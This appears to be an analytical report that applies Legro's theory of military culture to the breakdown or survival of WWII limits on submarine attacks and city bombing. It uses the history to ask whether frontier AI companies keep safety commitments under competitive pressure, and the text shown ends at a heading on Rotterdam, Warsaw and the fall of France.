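# Organizational culture and whether safety restraint survives competition: evidence from the Second World War and from AI companies

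## The question, the theory and how it is tested

Between the two world wars, governments tried to prohibit three ways of fighting that they considered inhumane: submarine attacks on merchant and passenger ships, the bombing of civilians, and poison gas. When war began in September 1939, Britain and Germany had accepted or soon accepted all three limits. The limit on submarine attacks broke down within weeks. The limit on bombing lasted about nine months and was gone within a year. Neither country used gas against the other, even as Germany collapsed in 1945.

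The contrast is useful because much else was the same across the cases. Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, points out that all three cases come from one conflict, so differences in the stakes cannot explain the different outcomes. Soldiers saw some use in all three means. The strength of the law does not explain the outcomes either. Both countries had reaffirmed the submarine rules in 1936, and no treaty covered bombing, yet the submarine rules failed first.

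Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability, now face a similar question about whether to keep a limit that holds them back when a rival may drop it. Several have promised restraint while competing with one another. Some of these promises are if-then commitments, under which the company will have stated safeguards in place or delay work if a model reaches a stated capability. Some include a competitor clause, which ties the company's commitment to what rival developers do.

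In this report, a country or company shows "restraint" when it has a means of competing but does not use it, under a rule that its rivals have also accepted or that it expects them to accept. For example, a country that has no poison gas shows no restraint by not using it.

### Preferences first, interaction second

Most theories of cooperation take the parties' aims as given and explain what happens when they meet. Legro (1995), in *Cooperation under Fire*, a book on Anglo-German restraint during the war, argues that the armed services' beliefs and customs about waging war determined what each country wanted from limits on the fighting, more than the balance of power or international norms did. Legro (1996), in *Culture and Preferences in the International Cooperation Two-Step*, divides the process into two steps. Each state first forms a preference, either for both sides to keep a limit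 or to be free of it itself. The states then act, watch each other and respond.

If both sides prefer restraint, the limit can survive. If one side prefers to be free of the limit, it breaks it, and the other usually follows even if it preferred restraint.

A textbook model of repeated dealings shows why the first step matters so much. Suppose that in each period a side receives R if both keep the limit, P if neither does, and T, the largest of the three, if it alone breaks. Suppose also that the rival answers any break by abandoning the limit for good. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a side gives to the next period compared with the present one. Keeping the limit pays when

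δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is 0.5, so even a fairly impatient government keeps its word. If P rises to 2.8, the threshold rises to about 0.91. Once P reaches R, the threshold is 1 and no amount of patience is enough. If officers have persuaded a government that the country would do at least as well in an unrestricted fight as under mutual restraint, the government has no reason to fear retaliation in kind. The model takes R, P and T as given, while Legro's claim is about where such values come from.

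### How a culture shapes what a state wants

Legro defines military culture as the beliefs and norms in an armed service about the best means of fighting wars. Doctrine is the part that people write down and teach, in plans, manuals, training and exercises. The broader idea of organizational culture came from business research into why Japanese firms outperformed Western firms with very similar formal structures. Many analysts attributed the difference to an organization's shared beliefs and habits about how its work is done and how it wins.

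New members absorb such beliefs, and those who conform win promotion, so the beliefs need not come from whoever is in charge. Legro's example is IBM, which had no written policy on clothing, although for many years employees who did not wear a white shirt and dark suit risked their careers. The beliefs can also persist when circumstances change, as in the many large companies that kept doing what they knew how to do after their markets had shifted.

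In a war, culture affects the government's choice partly by shaping how officers interpret evidence about the enemy's intentions, which is nearly always ambiguous. Suppose an enemy bomb falls on the wrong side of an agreed line. Officers whose way of war calls for bombing cities will tend to treat it as deliberate, publicize it and argue for retaliating. Officers who see no use for such bombing will tend to treat it as a mistake, keep the reports quiet and send reassurances to the other side.

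Spending also matters, though its effect is slower. A military service funds the tools that suit its preferred methods, and after some years those tools really do look more practical than the ones it underfunded. Organizational researchers call this the competency trap, in which long experience with one technique makes it seem the better choice even where an alternative is superior.

These earlier decisions limit the options in a crisis. A prime minister who wants to retaliate quickly can order only what the forces have equipped and trained for. Leaders may approve a means of warfare they had doubted for years because it is the only plan available.

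Legro uses the term organizational salience for how much an organization influences its superiors. Salience is higher when the organization has more of a monopoly on expertise, when the issue is more complex, and when time is shorter. Armed services in wartime rank high on all three, since few civilians can check a general's judgement, outsiders find operations hard to follow, and a cabinet often has only days or hours to alter plans that took years to prepare.

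Salience makes the theory more precise. When leaders have their own experts, a simple issue and months to think, their own calculations should count for more than the service's beliefs. But defenders of the theory can blame any failed prediction on low salience unless they judged salience beforehand. The idea also needs some adapting for companies, because a chief executive may share the engineers' expertise and beliefs, and the superior to be swayed may instead be a board, an investor or a government.

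### What each theory predicts

Four explanations compete throughout the cases. In plain form they come to this:

| Theory | Who breaks a limit first | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Organizational culture | The organization whose preferred way of winning the rule obstructs | An organization keeps a rule that blocks its favored method, or breaks one that costs that method nothing |
| Realism | The side that gains most from breaking | The side with most to gain holds back while another goes first |
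| Reciprocity | Nobody, so long as the others comply; each breaks when the other does | One side breaks while its rival is complying, or complies after its rival has broken |
| Structural organization theory | Any military that has the means and the routines for using it | A military with the weapon, the plans and the trained troops works to preserve the limit |

Realism is the theory that states choose what improves their position relative to rivals, given the balance of power. The theory is appealingly simple, because a realist can make a prediction without knowing what officers believe. But nobody can observe in advance what a state would gain by breaking a limit, so governments rely on estimates, which in war come largely from the services. An air force convinced that bombing breaks civilian morale will report large expected gains from bombing. A historian who finds those figures in the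 cabinet papers may correctly conclude that the government made a strategic calculation, but the air force's culture had already shaped the figures.

Reciprocity means keeping a limit while the rival keeps it and dropping it when the rival does. Morrow's *Order within Anarchy* uses game theory to develop a related account, in which the laws of war restrain armies by giving each side firm expectations of the other. Morrow finds that violations come early in a war and that compliance varies by issue, depending on how much opportunity individuals have to commit violations on their own. The treatment of prisoners in both world wars also depended heavily on how willing each state was to limit violence at all. That willingness is very close to what Legro means by a preference, so the two accounts conflict less than the table suggests. Reciprocity alone explains why a country abandons a limit after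 its rival does, but not why the rival abandoned it first.

Structural organization theory assumes that organizations with similar structures and functions behave alike, and that all of them seek autonomy, growth and certainty. It predicts that armed forces will prefer offensive plans and dislike civilian interference in operations. On this view, soldiers may not want a war, but once in one they want to use every available means, because holding some weapons back can lead to more deaths. The theory therefore predicts that every military will push to escalate. Legro concedes that the cultural theory makes the same prediction wherever a service's preferred way of war calls for the forbidden means. Only cases in which a service could have used a weapon but tried to avoid it can distinguish the two theories.

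Accidents complicate matters. Inadvertent escalation is the crossing of a limit that begins with an accident or an unauthorized act, and the 1994 article deals mainly with this. It brings in two further explanations:

- Friction is the term of the Prussian military theorist Carl von Clausewitz for everything that goes wrong between a plan and its execution. Accidents on this view are unpredictable, though one should expect more of them where operations are complex, fighting is intense and information is poor.
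- The security dilemma is the problem that one state's defensive measures make others feel less safe. It is most dangerous when surprise brings a large advantage, or when a side must use its weapons early or lose them. In a story about King Arthur's last battle, two suspicious armies are negotiating when a soldier draws his sword to kill a snake, and both sides take this for the signal to fight.

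Legro separates the cause of an accident from its consequences. People under pressure tend to make mistakes that reflect their training, so culture can affect which accidents happen. It has a larger effect afterwards, when someone must decide whether what happened was accidental or deliberate. Legro admits that friction, the competing explanation, is hard to test because almost any wartime mishap fits it. Friction also doesn't explain why governments forgive one mishap and retaliate for another.

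### First breaks and following breaks

A first break means abandoning a shared limit before any rival does, and a following break means abandoning it in response to a rival's break. The theory concerns what states wanted, so the coding has to record preferences as well as conduct. A state that dropped a limit only because its rival already had still counts as preferring restraint.

The submarine war shows why the coding rule matters. By October 1939 Germany was attacking British merchant shipping largely without restriction, and Britain did the same to German shipping only in the spring of 1940. A simple tally of conduct would count both states as violators, whereas under the coding rule Germany preferred to be free of the limit and Britain preferred to keep it. Without the rule, almost every failed limit would have two equally guilty parties, and researchers could not tell a theory about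 first breaks from a theory about retaliation.

The rule has a weakness, because the order of events does not show what anybody wanted. A government that would like to be rid of a limit may simply wait for a pretext. The cultural theory predicts this, since officers who favor a forbidden weapon are expected to seize on the enemy's mistakes. To tell a reluctant follower from an eager one, a historian needs documents from before the rival's act that show, for example, whether the air staff was already pressing for the raid or the prime minister had already asked for a date.

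The rule also leaves out the behavior that reciprocity explains best. A country that kept a limit until its rival broke it acted as reciprocity predicts, but the coding counts it only as preferring restraint. Culture may determine which country breaks a limit first while reciprocity determines how the others respond, and a test built around first breaks will understate the role of reciprocity.

### Reading a culture before the outcome

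The most obvious danger in a cultural explanation is circularity. If someone infers that a navy had an aggressive submarine culture because its submarines sank passenger liners, and then uses that culture to explain the sinkings, no evidence could count against the explanation. Researchers can avoid this by establishing what the organization believed from material that predates the outcome, writing down what the theory predicts, and only then looking at what happened.

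Legro looks for a military's culture in planning documents, internal exercises, correspondence, the development of doctrine, interviews and the memoirs of participants. Documents from well before the war are better evidence than memoirs, because they can't have been written to justify decisions taken in 1939 or 1940. An admiral writing memoirs in the 1950s knows how the war went and may remember the 1930s accordingly. Legro's evidence that the Royal Navy saw the battleship as the final arbiter of combat at sea includes a committee report from March 1920. Instructions for the German air force from November 1935 ranked destroying enemy air power first, supporting the army and navy second, and anything resembling strategic bombing (attacks on an enemy's cities and industry far behind the front) last.

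A second worry, which dating the evidence does not remove, is that a service's culture may only reflect its country's situation. If services come to believe whatever suits their geography, culture adds nothing to realism. Legro largely leaves aside where cultures come from, but he does offer a check. Until the late 1930s the Royal Navy's main expected opponent was Japan, an island country whose trade was very exposed to attack. Britain could not afford the battleships for a Pacific war. Submarines were cheaper, yet the navy never seriously considered using them to blockade Japan. This is only one example, but it is the right kind, because the navy's beliefs conflicted with its strategic interest.

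The design also uses what social scientists call least likely cases. Legro chose decisions about the use of force in war because external, material pressures are usually expected to dominate there. If beliefs inside an organization still shape the outcome in a fight for national survival, they ought to matter where the pressure is lighter, which is why it is tempting to apply the wartime evidence to companies. This inference is strong only where the material pressures clearly favored one course. Where the strategic arguments for breaking a limit and for keeping it were nearly even, culture could decide the outcome without showing realism to be wrong. The sample is also tiny, since three limits and two countries give six observations that are not independent of one another.

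Armed services differ from companies in ways that could weaken the inference. Legro notes that professional militaries form in a society set apart from the nation they serve and have no domestic competitors. A company can lose customers and staff to rivals, so its culture may be weaker than an army's or more like that of its competitors. A company's published safety policy is also written partly for customers, recruits and regulators, whereas a secret war plan was not meant to impress anybody. What people in a company fund, whom they promote and what they write to each other in private are likely to be better evidence of how they think they will win, when any of that becomes public.

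### Not the same thing as safety culture

Legro uses "culture" to mean an organization's beliefs about how to win. This differs from "safety culture", the phrase engineers and managers use for an organization's shared attention to preventing accidents, and neither determines the other. A submarine force might maintain its boats carefully, drill its crews well and rarely lose a man to carelessness, but believe that the way to win is to sink merchant ships without warning. It would have an excellent safety culture and still probably be the first to break a rule against such sinkings.

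On Legro's account, the British Army's lack of enthusiasm for gas had little to do with moral objections. Its officers resented the civilian chemists who had come with gas in the First World War, disliked the privileges of the special gas companies, and looked down on technical soldiers generally. Such an army may keep a humanitarian promise for years without being especially humane. By the same reasoning, an AI company full of people who sincerely worry about dangerous models could still drop a commitment early if those people also believe the company can do good only by staying at the front of the field.

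## Submarine attacks on merchant ships, 1939 to 1941

The London Protocol of 1936 required submarines to follow the rules that already applied to surface warships. A submarine could not sink a merchant ship without first putting its passengers, crew and papers in a place of safety, unless the ship persistently refused to stop or actively resisted a search. Lifeboats counted as a place of safety only if the sea and weather were calm enough and land or another ship was near.

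Obeying the rules was dangerous because a submarine's best protection is staying hidden. To search a ship, the crew had to surface, where aircraft and warships could attack them, and stay there while the people on the ship got off. A merchant ship with a gun could sink the submarine, and one with a radio could report its position. Submarines also had almost no room for passengers, so a captain far from land who could not find another vessel to take them often had to let the ship go.

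Britain, which had the largest surface fleet and depended on imports, had wanted to go further and proposed abolishing the submarine at the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22. Its delegate Lord Lee denied any selfish motive. The other powers condemned Germany's submarine campaign in the First World War but wanted to keep their submarines. The conference instead drafted rules for submarine use, which never took effect because France refused to ratify them. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 again included an article on submarine use, and when the rest of the treaty lapsed in 1936, the powers kept that article in force without a time limit. By July 1938, according to Hansard (1938), the record of the British Parliament, 37 countries had joined the 11 signatories.

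In *The Naval Practices of Belligerents in World War II*, Mallison and Mallison use the conference records to show a serious gap in the text. When an Italian delegate at Washington asked for a definition of a merchant ship, the American Elihu Root replied that no term in international law was better understood. The lawyers who drafted the 1930 text put on record that a ship taking part in hostilities could lose its protection, but the treaty did not explain what taking part meant. It might include carrying a gun, sailing in a convoy or radioing a warning. Each of these made a ship safer from submarines but also gave a submarine captain a better excuse to sink it without warning.

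### Germany's orders and its training

German submarine commanders began the war under strict orders to obey the Protocol. The navy had copied its rules into the prize code it gave to commanders of U-boats (submarines), and Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, repeated the order by wire on 3 September 1939. Hitler wanted restraint for political reasons. He still hoped to avoid a full war with Britain, and unrestricted U-boat attacks had helped bring the United States into the previous war. The Foreign Ministry also worried about opinion in neutral countries and objected when the navy asked for looser rules.

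In 1935 the navy ordered Dönitz to rebuild its submarine service, according to the introduction to *The Conduct of the War at Sea*, an essay by Dönitz. He revived the First World War doctrine of an offensive against trade. Legro finds that the German navy had a pro-submarine culture no other country matched. The U-boats attracted some of the navy's most ambitious officers, who were trained above all to be aggressive and never to miss an opportunity. They received so little training in telling lawful targets from unlawful ones that the navy had to send out instructions on the procedure on the eve of war.

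In *The Trial of Admiral Doenitz* (Naval History and Heritage Command), an American naval observer at the trial found it hard to believe that Dönitz had kept his strong faith in attacks on merchant shipping to himself. The pre-war training is better evidence than this postwar impression.

### The Athenia

When Britain declared war on 3 September, 18 of Germany's 26 ocean-going U-boats were already in position around the British Isles. That evening, 250 miles northwest of Ireland, U-30's young captain, Lemp, fired two torpedoes at a British ship, the passenger liner Athenia. The sinking killed 112 people, and 1,088 took to the lifeboats.

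Lemp claimed to have mistaken the liner for an auxiliary cruiser, a merchant ship armed for naval use, because it was zigzagging and showed no lights. According to Legro, it was not zigzagging and its lights were on. The evening was clear, and U-30 came within about 800 yards, close enough to see that the liner had lifeboats and no guns. Hitler and Erich Raeder, the head of the navy, refused to believe that a U-boat had sunk it. Dönitz, who had trained the captains, thought it quite possible. The leadership learned what had happened only when Lemp returned at the end of the month, and he received only a mild rebuke.

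One sinking can't prove much about a culture, and Lemp may simply have been nervous and made a mistake on the first day of the war. Legro argues that Lemp's orders, the weather and the lack of any threat to U-30 all favored waiting, so training most likely explains why he erred by attacking.

The navy's next step is more revealing because it was deliberate. On 22 September a staff paper proposed that the leadership give its "silent approval" to sinking darkened ships without warning in waters that only British vessels used. Captains would write in their war diaries that they had mistaken the ships for warships, which was Lemp's excuse. Dönitz and another officer testified after the war that the navy never issued such an order, but Peter Padfield, a biographer of Dönitz, maintains that the practice was official policy.

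Britain insisted that Germany had sunk the Athenia deliberately. It took defensive measures, some of which broke the spirit of the Protocol if not its letter, and U-boat officers cited these measures to their superiors as grounds for lifting the restrictions. By 17 October, just over six weeks into the war, Germany had ordered attacks without warning on all enemy merchant ships. It also declared large parts of the North Atlantic an operational zone, where it accepted no responsibility for damage to any ship.

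### How little Germany stood to gain

On military grounds alone, Germany had little reason to rush into unrestricted submarine warfare. It could normally keep eight or nine of its 26 boats, about a third, on station at a time. In a memorandum dated 3 September, the day the Athenia sank, Dönitz argued that a campaign against merchant shipping would take 300 boats, which at the same rate would have put about 100 on station. Starting an unrestricted campaign immediately would have brought a few easy sinkings before Britain organized its convoys, but Legro finds that nobody expected a significant strategic advantage from it. Starting early also risked another war with the United States.

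There were still arguments for starting early. In *Commerce Raiding*, a collection of historical case studies, Elleman and Paine (2013) conclude that a campaign against a sea power's trade has to work quickly, because the defender uses any delay to build protection. Germany also had little to fear from retaliation in kind, since British surface ships cleared much of its merchant shipping from the seas at the start of the war. The model of repeated dealings gives no firm prediction in this case, because the gain from breaking the limit and the penalty for it were both small. Hitler held back mainly because of what neutral countries might do, which the model does not include.

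That reason partly weakened in October, when Hitler offered Britain peace in a speech on the 6th and the prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, rejected the offer on the 12th. The order to attack without warning followed within days. Realism can reasonably explain this part, since Hitler had less cause to spare British ships once Britain had refused to settle. But the danger of provoking the United States had not changed, and naval officers had been pressing for looser rules since September. If the German navy had thought as little of submarines as the British navy did, Hitler would probably not have faced that pressure.

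### Britain's battleship navy

British naval officers regarded the submarine as a weapon for weaker powers. They expected their own submarines to gather intelligence and, with luck, occasionally attack an enemy warship. The navy did not train crews or design submarines to attack merchant ships. It was also complacent about German U-boats, because officers believed that ASDIC, an early form of sonar, would detect them. They thought so little of submarines that they never tested ASDIC hard enough to discover its flaws.

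On 10 September, a week after the Athenia was sunk, Britain had its own accident when the submarine Triton torpedoed another British submarine, the Oxley. British submariners had hunted U-boats successfully in the First World War, and the day before the accident their commander had asked to use them more in that role. British boats also carried listening gear suited to attacking other submarines, while the gear on German boats suited attacks on shipping.

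Legro argues that each navy accidentally sank the kind of vessel it had trained to sink. The parallel rests on only two events, and British captains had fewer enemy merchant ships that they could sink by mistake.

The case of the Bremen is better evidence, because the submarine's captain had time to choose. On 12 December 1939 the British submarine Salmon sighted the German liner 2,000 yards away and could easily have torpedoed it from under water. The captain instead surfaced and ordered the Bremen to stop for a search. A German aircraft then appeared and drove the Salmon off. The Bremen was serving as a troopship, which made it a lawful target. The captain reported that he had no special instructions about the ship and felt bound by international law, which the navy had stressed to its submarine commanders at the beginning of the war.

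By then Germany had been attacking British merchant ships without warning for about eight weeks. If Britain had been following strict reciprocity, its restraint would have ended in October, so the Salmon's conduct is evidence against that explanation. Clear orders do not explain why the Salmon and U-30 acted differently either, because Lemp's orders were just as clear. Unlike the German orders, the British orders matched what the crews expected to do.

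Britain gave up little by showing restraint, though, because its surface fleet was already stopping most German trade and it wanted American sympathy. Culture and self-interest both favored restraint, so the Bremen case alone cannot separate their effects. The main evidence that beliefs mattered independently is that the navy had earlier neglected submarines even when planning for a war against Japan.

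Britain gave up the limit in the spring of 1940. Germany had invaded Norway by sea in April, which brought many German transports within reach of British submarines, but German aircraft made it extremely dangerous for the submarines to surface there. On 8 May the Admiralty, which ran the navy, announced that all vessels in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway, should be sunk on sight. Under the coding rule, this is a following break. But Britain waited about six months after the German order and then acted when it had targets worth sinking, so the timing fits realism better than reciprocity or culture.

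### British guns on merchant ships, and the Nuremberg judgment

Dönitz's defenders argued that Britain acted first and so ended the merchant ships' protection. Under a British handbook of 1938, masters of merchant ships could open fire on a submarine before it had attacked or demanded surrender if the enemy adopted a policy of sinking without warning. Later instructions announced that the enemy had adopted this policy. The Admiralty also put guns on merchant ships and told them to radio the position of any submarine they saw. On 1 October 1939 it announced that it had ordered them to ram U-boats where possible. Citizendium's *Karl Doenitz* quotes the defense argument at Dönitz's trial that orders to resist had taken such ships outside the London rules altogether.

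This argument has some force for the weeks after the sinking of the Athenia. Each gun on a merchant ship made it more dangerous for a U-boat to surface and search the ship, as the theory of the security dilemma describes. Legro rightly rejects the theory as an explanation for the sinking itself, because nothing threatened U-30 that evening. But the handbook's permission to fire first depended on German conduct, and the sinking gave Britain its grounds for thinking the condition had been met. The German staff paper about darkened ships also came nine days before the British announcement about ramming.

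In 1946, the International Military Tribunal at Nuremberg, which tried the surviving German leaders, accepted part of Dönitz's defense and refused to hold him guilty for submarine warfare against armed British merchant ships. But it found that sinking neutral ships without warning in the operational zones violated the Protocol, because the governments that wrote it had known about such zones from the First World War and had made no exception for them.

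The Nuremberg Tribunal found another breach of submarine law in Dönitz's orders not to rescue the crews of sunken ships, according to CIMSEC's *Sinking the “Fellowship of the Sea”*, an essay on naval law. It did not find that he had deliberately ordered the killing of survivors. Dönitz received ten years in prison, but the Tribunal stated that the sentence did not rest on his breaches of submarine law. It cited Britain's order to sink ships on sight in the Skagerrak and the unrestricted submarine war that the United States had waged in the Pacific.

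Mallison and Mallison think the judges were wrong about neutral ships. Many sailed in the same convoys as British ships, and from the summer of 1940 Britain closed all Commonwealth ports to ships without a British warrant. In the defense speech reproduced by the Harvard Law School Nuremberg Trials Project, counsel said that U-boats had never had permission to attack neutral ships outside the announced zone, and that Sweden, Switzerland and Turkey had kept up their sea trade along agreed routes. These points bear on the fairness of the verdict, but they don't explain the German order of October 1939, which came months before the warrants.

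The judgment is weak evidence of why Germany attacked merchant ships. The judges had to decide whether Dönitz was guilty, and they could excuse attacks on armed ships without deciding whether Germany would have attacked unarmed ones anyway.

### The American order of 7 December 1941

The United States is harder for the cultural theory to explain than Britain or Germany. Its navy also centered on the battleship, and Legro groups it with Britain's as a service that ignored the submarine despite its potential value in a war with Japan. At the Washington conference, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, had read out a report predicting that the American people's sense of fair play would bring down any administration that tried unlimited submarine warfare. According to the theory, a navy with these beliefs should have tried to keep the limit.

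The US Navy dropped its limit on submarine attacks against merchant ships on the first day of the war with Japan. According to HistoryNet's *Execute Against Japan*, Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations, ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan at 5:52 p.m. Eastern time on 7 December 1941. The first bombs had fallen on Pearl Harbor about four and a half hours earlier. The order was secret, so neutral ships had no warning.

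Legro attributes the American reversal to the loss of the battleships at Pearl Harbor. Japanese aircraft sank or damaged all eight that were in port, and the navy could no longer fight the war between battle fleets that it had planned. Submarines were among the few vessels that could still attack Japan. On this account, the reversal does not contradict the theory, because a sudden shock had destroyed the ships on which the navy's old culture depended, and its preference changed as a result.

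Joel Holwitt, a US Navy submarine officer, gives a different account in the book *Execute against Japan*. StrategyPage's *Book Review* credits him with demolishing the common view that the navy turned to unrestricted warfare only because of the attack on Pearl Harbor. According to another review, by Doughty (2016), the navy had debated how to fight Japan at sea months earlier, and the Naval War College and experienced submariners had argued for unrestricted warfare. Planners were already working on a blockade that would cut off Japan's oil and other raw materials. Holwitt also argues that Japan attacked civilian merchant ships first, but the US order was sent on the afternoon of the Pearl Harbor attack, so it can hardly have been a considered response to what Japanese submarines had done.

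Holwitt has the better case on the decision itself. Stark could not have worked out so large a reversal of American policy in a few hours, while reports of the damage were still coming in. The loss of the battleships may have made other officers readier to accept the order, but it cannot have produced the idea, which the navy had debated months before. Realism explains the idea well, because Japan went to war over raw materials from Southeast Asia and had only about 525,000 tons of tankers to carry its oil.

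A defender of the cultural theory could plausibly answer that the War College and the submariners formed a subculture. Legro accepts that a large organization usually has several cultures, one of which tends to dominate. But this answer makes the theory much less useful for prediction. Anyone who studied the dominant beliefs of the American navy in 1940 would have expected restraint, and would have been wrong because a minority had a different policy ready.

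### What the shock changed, and how slowly

Legro's account works better for the period after the order, because the submarine force had not prepared to carry it out. *The Victory of Unrestricted Submarine Warfare* (Holwitt, 2009), a chapter of the same book, quotes Dick Voge, who had commanded the submarine Sealion before the war. Voge found the order as startling as the Japanese attack and recalled that the crews had prepared for an "orthodox" and "ethical" war. Moral objections disappeared almost at once. Another officer, Barney Sieglaff, asked who could have qualms about killing Japanese after the carnage at Pearl Harbor, and reasoned that every Japanese ship was helping the war effort in some way.

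Skills and habits took much longer to change. Peacetime exercises had produced unrealistic tactics and timid commanders. The main torpedo often ran too deep, exploded early or failed to explode. The navy's Bureau of Ordnance had never tested the new warhead with a live shot, and it blamed the crews' aim. Submariners did not have reliable torpedoes until October 1943, after officers in the Pacific had test-fired them into fishing nets and underwater cliffs. American submarines sank 180 Japanese ships in 1942, while German U-boats sank as many Allied ships in just two months of that year.

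The navy changed its submarine culture largely by replacing captains, by the usual estimate about a third of them in the first year or so of the war. Holwitt reports that some could not handle the stress of combat and that others were not aggressive enough for the navy. Dudley Morton took over the Wahoo from a captain relieved for lack of aggressiveness. In January 1943 Morton entered a Japanese-held harbor in New Guinea, using an enlarged almanac map as a chart, and sank a destroyer at point-blank range. He had sunk 19 ships by the time he died that October. His second-in-command, Dick O'Kane, later became the most successful American submarine captain of the war.

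With the new captains and working torpedoes, American submarines sank 603 ships in 1944. Over the whole war they sank 1,113 merchant ships, totaling nearly 4.8 million tons. Japan had begun the war with 6.3 million tons. After the surrender, the Japanese cabinet named the loss of shipping as the greatest cause of defeat.

Success on that scale is also a problem for realism, because a navy guided by strategic advantage should have trained its captains in the 1930s for a campaign that promised such large gains. Beliefs about battleships help to explain why it didn't, but not every failure was cultural. Holwitt blames the untested warhead on cost-cutting and misguided secrecy.

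The navy's written rules changed less than anything else. The first submarine to leave Pearl Harbor on patrol carried a letter authorizing unrestricted warfare, because the legal position was so doubtful. When the navy revised and reissued its instructions on the law of maritime warfare in April 1944, it still required American submarines to obey the submarine article of the 1930 treaty. Holwitt considers the campaign a plain violation of international law and of those instructions. Mallison and Mallison disagree about the law and hold that merchant ships serving a country's war effort were lawful targets.

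The leaders of the submarine force also set no new limits to replace the old one. In late 1943 Slade Cutter, another of the leading captains, followed his orders literally and destroyed a number of sampans, small Japanese boats that happened to cross his submarine's path. Anyone relying on the 1944 instructions would have thought the United States still followed a rule it had abandoned on its first day at war.

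## The bombing of cities in 1940

When the war began, only promises limited the bombing of cities. On 1 September 1939, US President Franklin Roosevelt asked the European powers to declare that they would not bomb civilians or unfortified towns. Hitler and Chamberlain agreed the same day. Britain and France followed with a joint declaration, but reserved the right to act as they saw fit if the enemy broke the limit. *The Bombers and the Bombed* (Overy, 2014), a history of the Allied air war, notes that none of these promises had any force in international law.

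Britain wanted the limit to hold, largely because it expected to suffer more than Germany without one. In 1934 military planners estimated that a week of German bombing would cause 150,000 casualties and leave millions homeless. According to Legro, Britain even considered giving up the naval blockade, its best weapon at sea, in exchange for rules on air warfare. The French also urged caution because Germany had the stronger air force and French factories had little protection. In October 1939 the cabinet decided that an attack on German industry would be justified only if Germany killed large numbers of Allied civilians from the air or invaded Belgium (Sallagar, *The Road to Total War*, 1969).

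Britain bombed targets in German cities about four months before Germany began its main assault on London. A realist who read these estimates would have expected Britain to be the last to start.

### What the Royal Air Force believed

After the First World War the Royal Air Force (RAF) taught that a massive attack on an enemy's industry and morale was the best way to prevent a war or win one. Hugh Trenchard, its chief for most of the 1920s, held that bombing's effect on morale outweighed its material effect by 20 to 1. Overy says the RAF could not verify its assumptions about how easily an enemy society would crack. According to Legro, Trenchard was known for keeping only officers who agreed with him, and the new staff college, cadet college and technical schools passed on the doctrine.

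Experience in the empire seemed to confirm the RAF's belief in bombing. It used small numbers of aircraft to control rebellious tribes, usually in clear weather and with little or no opposition. In 1938 three aircraft subdued a chief in southern Africa by destroying his camp and driving off his cattle. The officers who later directed the bombing of Germany had all taken part in such operations. One of them, Charles Portal, told Churchill in 1941 that the campaign against German cities was the same policy on a much larger scale.

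Most other air forces learned from the Spanish Civil War the value of supporting troops and winning control of the air, but Overy finds that the RAF based its doctrine mainly on its work in the empire. The first edition of the RAF's *War Manual*, published in 1935, called the bomb the chief weapon of an air force.

The RAF spent much less effort on making bombing work. In September 1939 its bombing force, Bomber Command, had 488 aircraft, and nearly half its squadrons flew light bombers. Most of the aircraft could not fly beyond the western edge of Germany. Crews steered by landmarks or the stars and aimed with a bombsight much like those used in the previous war. In trials, only 3 percent of bombs dropped from high altitude in daylight were likely to hit their target. In 1938 the head of Bomber Command, Edgar Ludlow-Hewitt, warned that an attempt to bomb Germany "might end in major disaster".

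This neglect fits poorly with Legro's theory, which predicts that a service will put money and attention into its favored method. Overy blames an air force culture that played down technique and kept moving senior officers between jobs. Trenchard's ratio may also have contributed, because it implied that bombs did most of their damage through fear and so were not wasted if they missed a factory.

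The doctrine shaped the plans. The RAF entered the war with sixteen plans for its bombers, and none committed the force to help an army in the field. Planners prepared only two of the sixteen seriously, and one of those was for an attack on German industry, particularly in the Ruhr.

### The Luftwaffe's different priorities

Germany's air force, the Luftwaffe, was also an independent service with bombers and plans for strategic bombing, so structural organization theory predicts that it would push for escalation just as hard. But its pre-war instructions ranked strategic bombing last. Even its heavier bombers had to be able to dive onto a target, which made them less effective for long-range attacks on cities. Legro attributes this to a military tradition centered on land war.

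The historian Williamson Murray argues that the Luftwaffe did put considerable emphasis on strategic bombing. Legro replies that officers who favored it were a subculture that never came to dominate. The same argument was weak for the American submariners of 1941, but it has better support in the German case because instructions from 1935 and 1939 and Hitler's invasion directive of July 1940 all give much the same order of priorities.

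*Airpower in 20th Century*, a collection on air doctrine, offers some support for Murray. It reports that Luftwaffe commanders advocated attacking British industrial sites, while Hitler first wanted to cross Belgium and the Netherlands, neutralize the French air force and destroy the Allied armies. If so, Hitler's strategy restrained the Luftwaffe at least as much as its own culture did. Legro's contrast is easier to defend if it covers only attacks meant to break civilian morale, which the Luftwaffe had never adopted as a way to win.

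### The British decision of May 1940

On 7 May 1940 Churchill, then the minister in charge of the navy, argued in cabinet against unrestricted bombing because he thought Germany was stronger in the air. Three days later Germany invaded Belgium, the Netherlands and France, and Churchill replaced Chamberlain as prime minister.

On the night of 11 May, 37 British bombers attacked industrial and transport targets in the Rhineland city of Mönchengladbach. They killed four people, including an Englishwoman who lived there. Overy treats this raid as the end of mutual restraint. Legro thinks it may have been an accident, and mentions another historian's suggestion that Bomber Command acted on its own authority while ministers were still debating. The evidence is inconclusive, but ministers showed little irritation on 15 May when they heard about further raids.

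On 12 May the War Cabinet agreed that moral and legal scruples no longer bound the RAF, and Churchill argued that Germany's conduct had given the Allies ample justification. The next day the cabinet approved an attack on oil and rail targets in Germany. On 15 May it authorized a general campaign against military objectives there, even where civilians were likely to die. The deputy prime minister, Clement Attlee, pressed hardest for the campaign, while Churchill worried about American opinion. That night 99 bombers set out for targets across the Ruhr.

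Germany did not retaliate for the British raids, although its leadership knew about them. Legro reports that Germany used its bombers strategically only once during the campaign in the west, in four days of attacks in June on aircraft factories in Paris and fuel stores in Marseilles. According to one of Hitler's generals, Hitler thought that somebody had panicked under the pressure of the battle in France, or that the RAF had acted on its own.

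Germany had made clear that its restraint depended on Britain's, so strict reciprocity predicts that it would respond in kind to British bombing. The theory of military culture explains events better, because the Luftwaffe was busy supporting the army's advance. Hitler also hoped for peace with Britain, but that hope cannot explain why his orders still allowed terror bombing only in retaliation, even after Britain had refused to yield in July.

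Another, simpler reason for Germany's patience is that the raids did very little harm. When the RAF photographed its targets in July, it found that ten attacks on aircraft factories had destroyed only a couple of hangars. Only one of 31 oil installations it had bombed appeared damaged.

### Rotterdam, Warsaw and the fall of France

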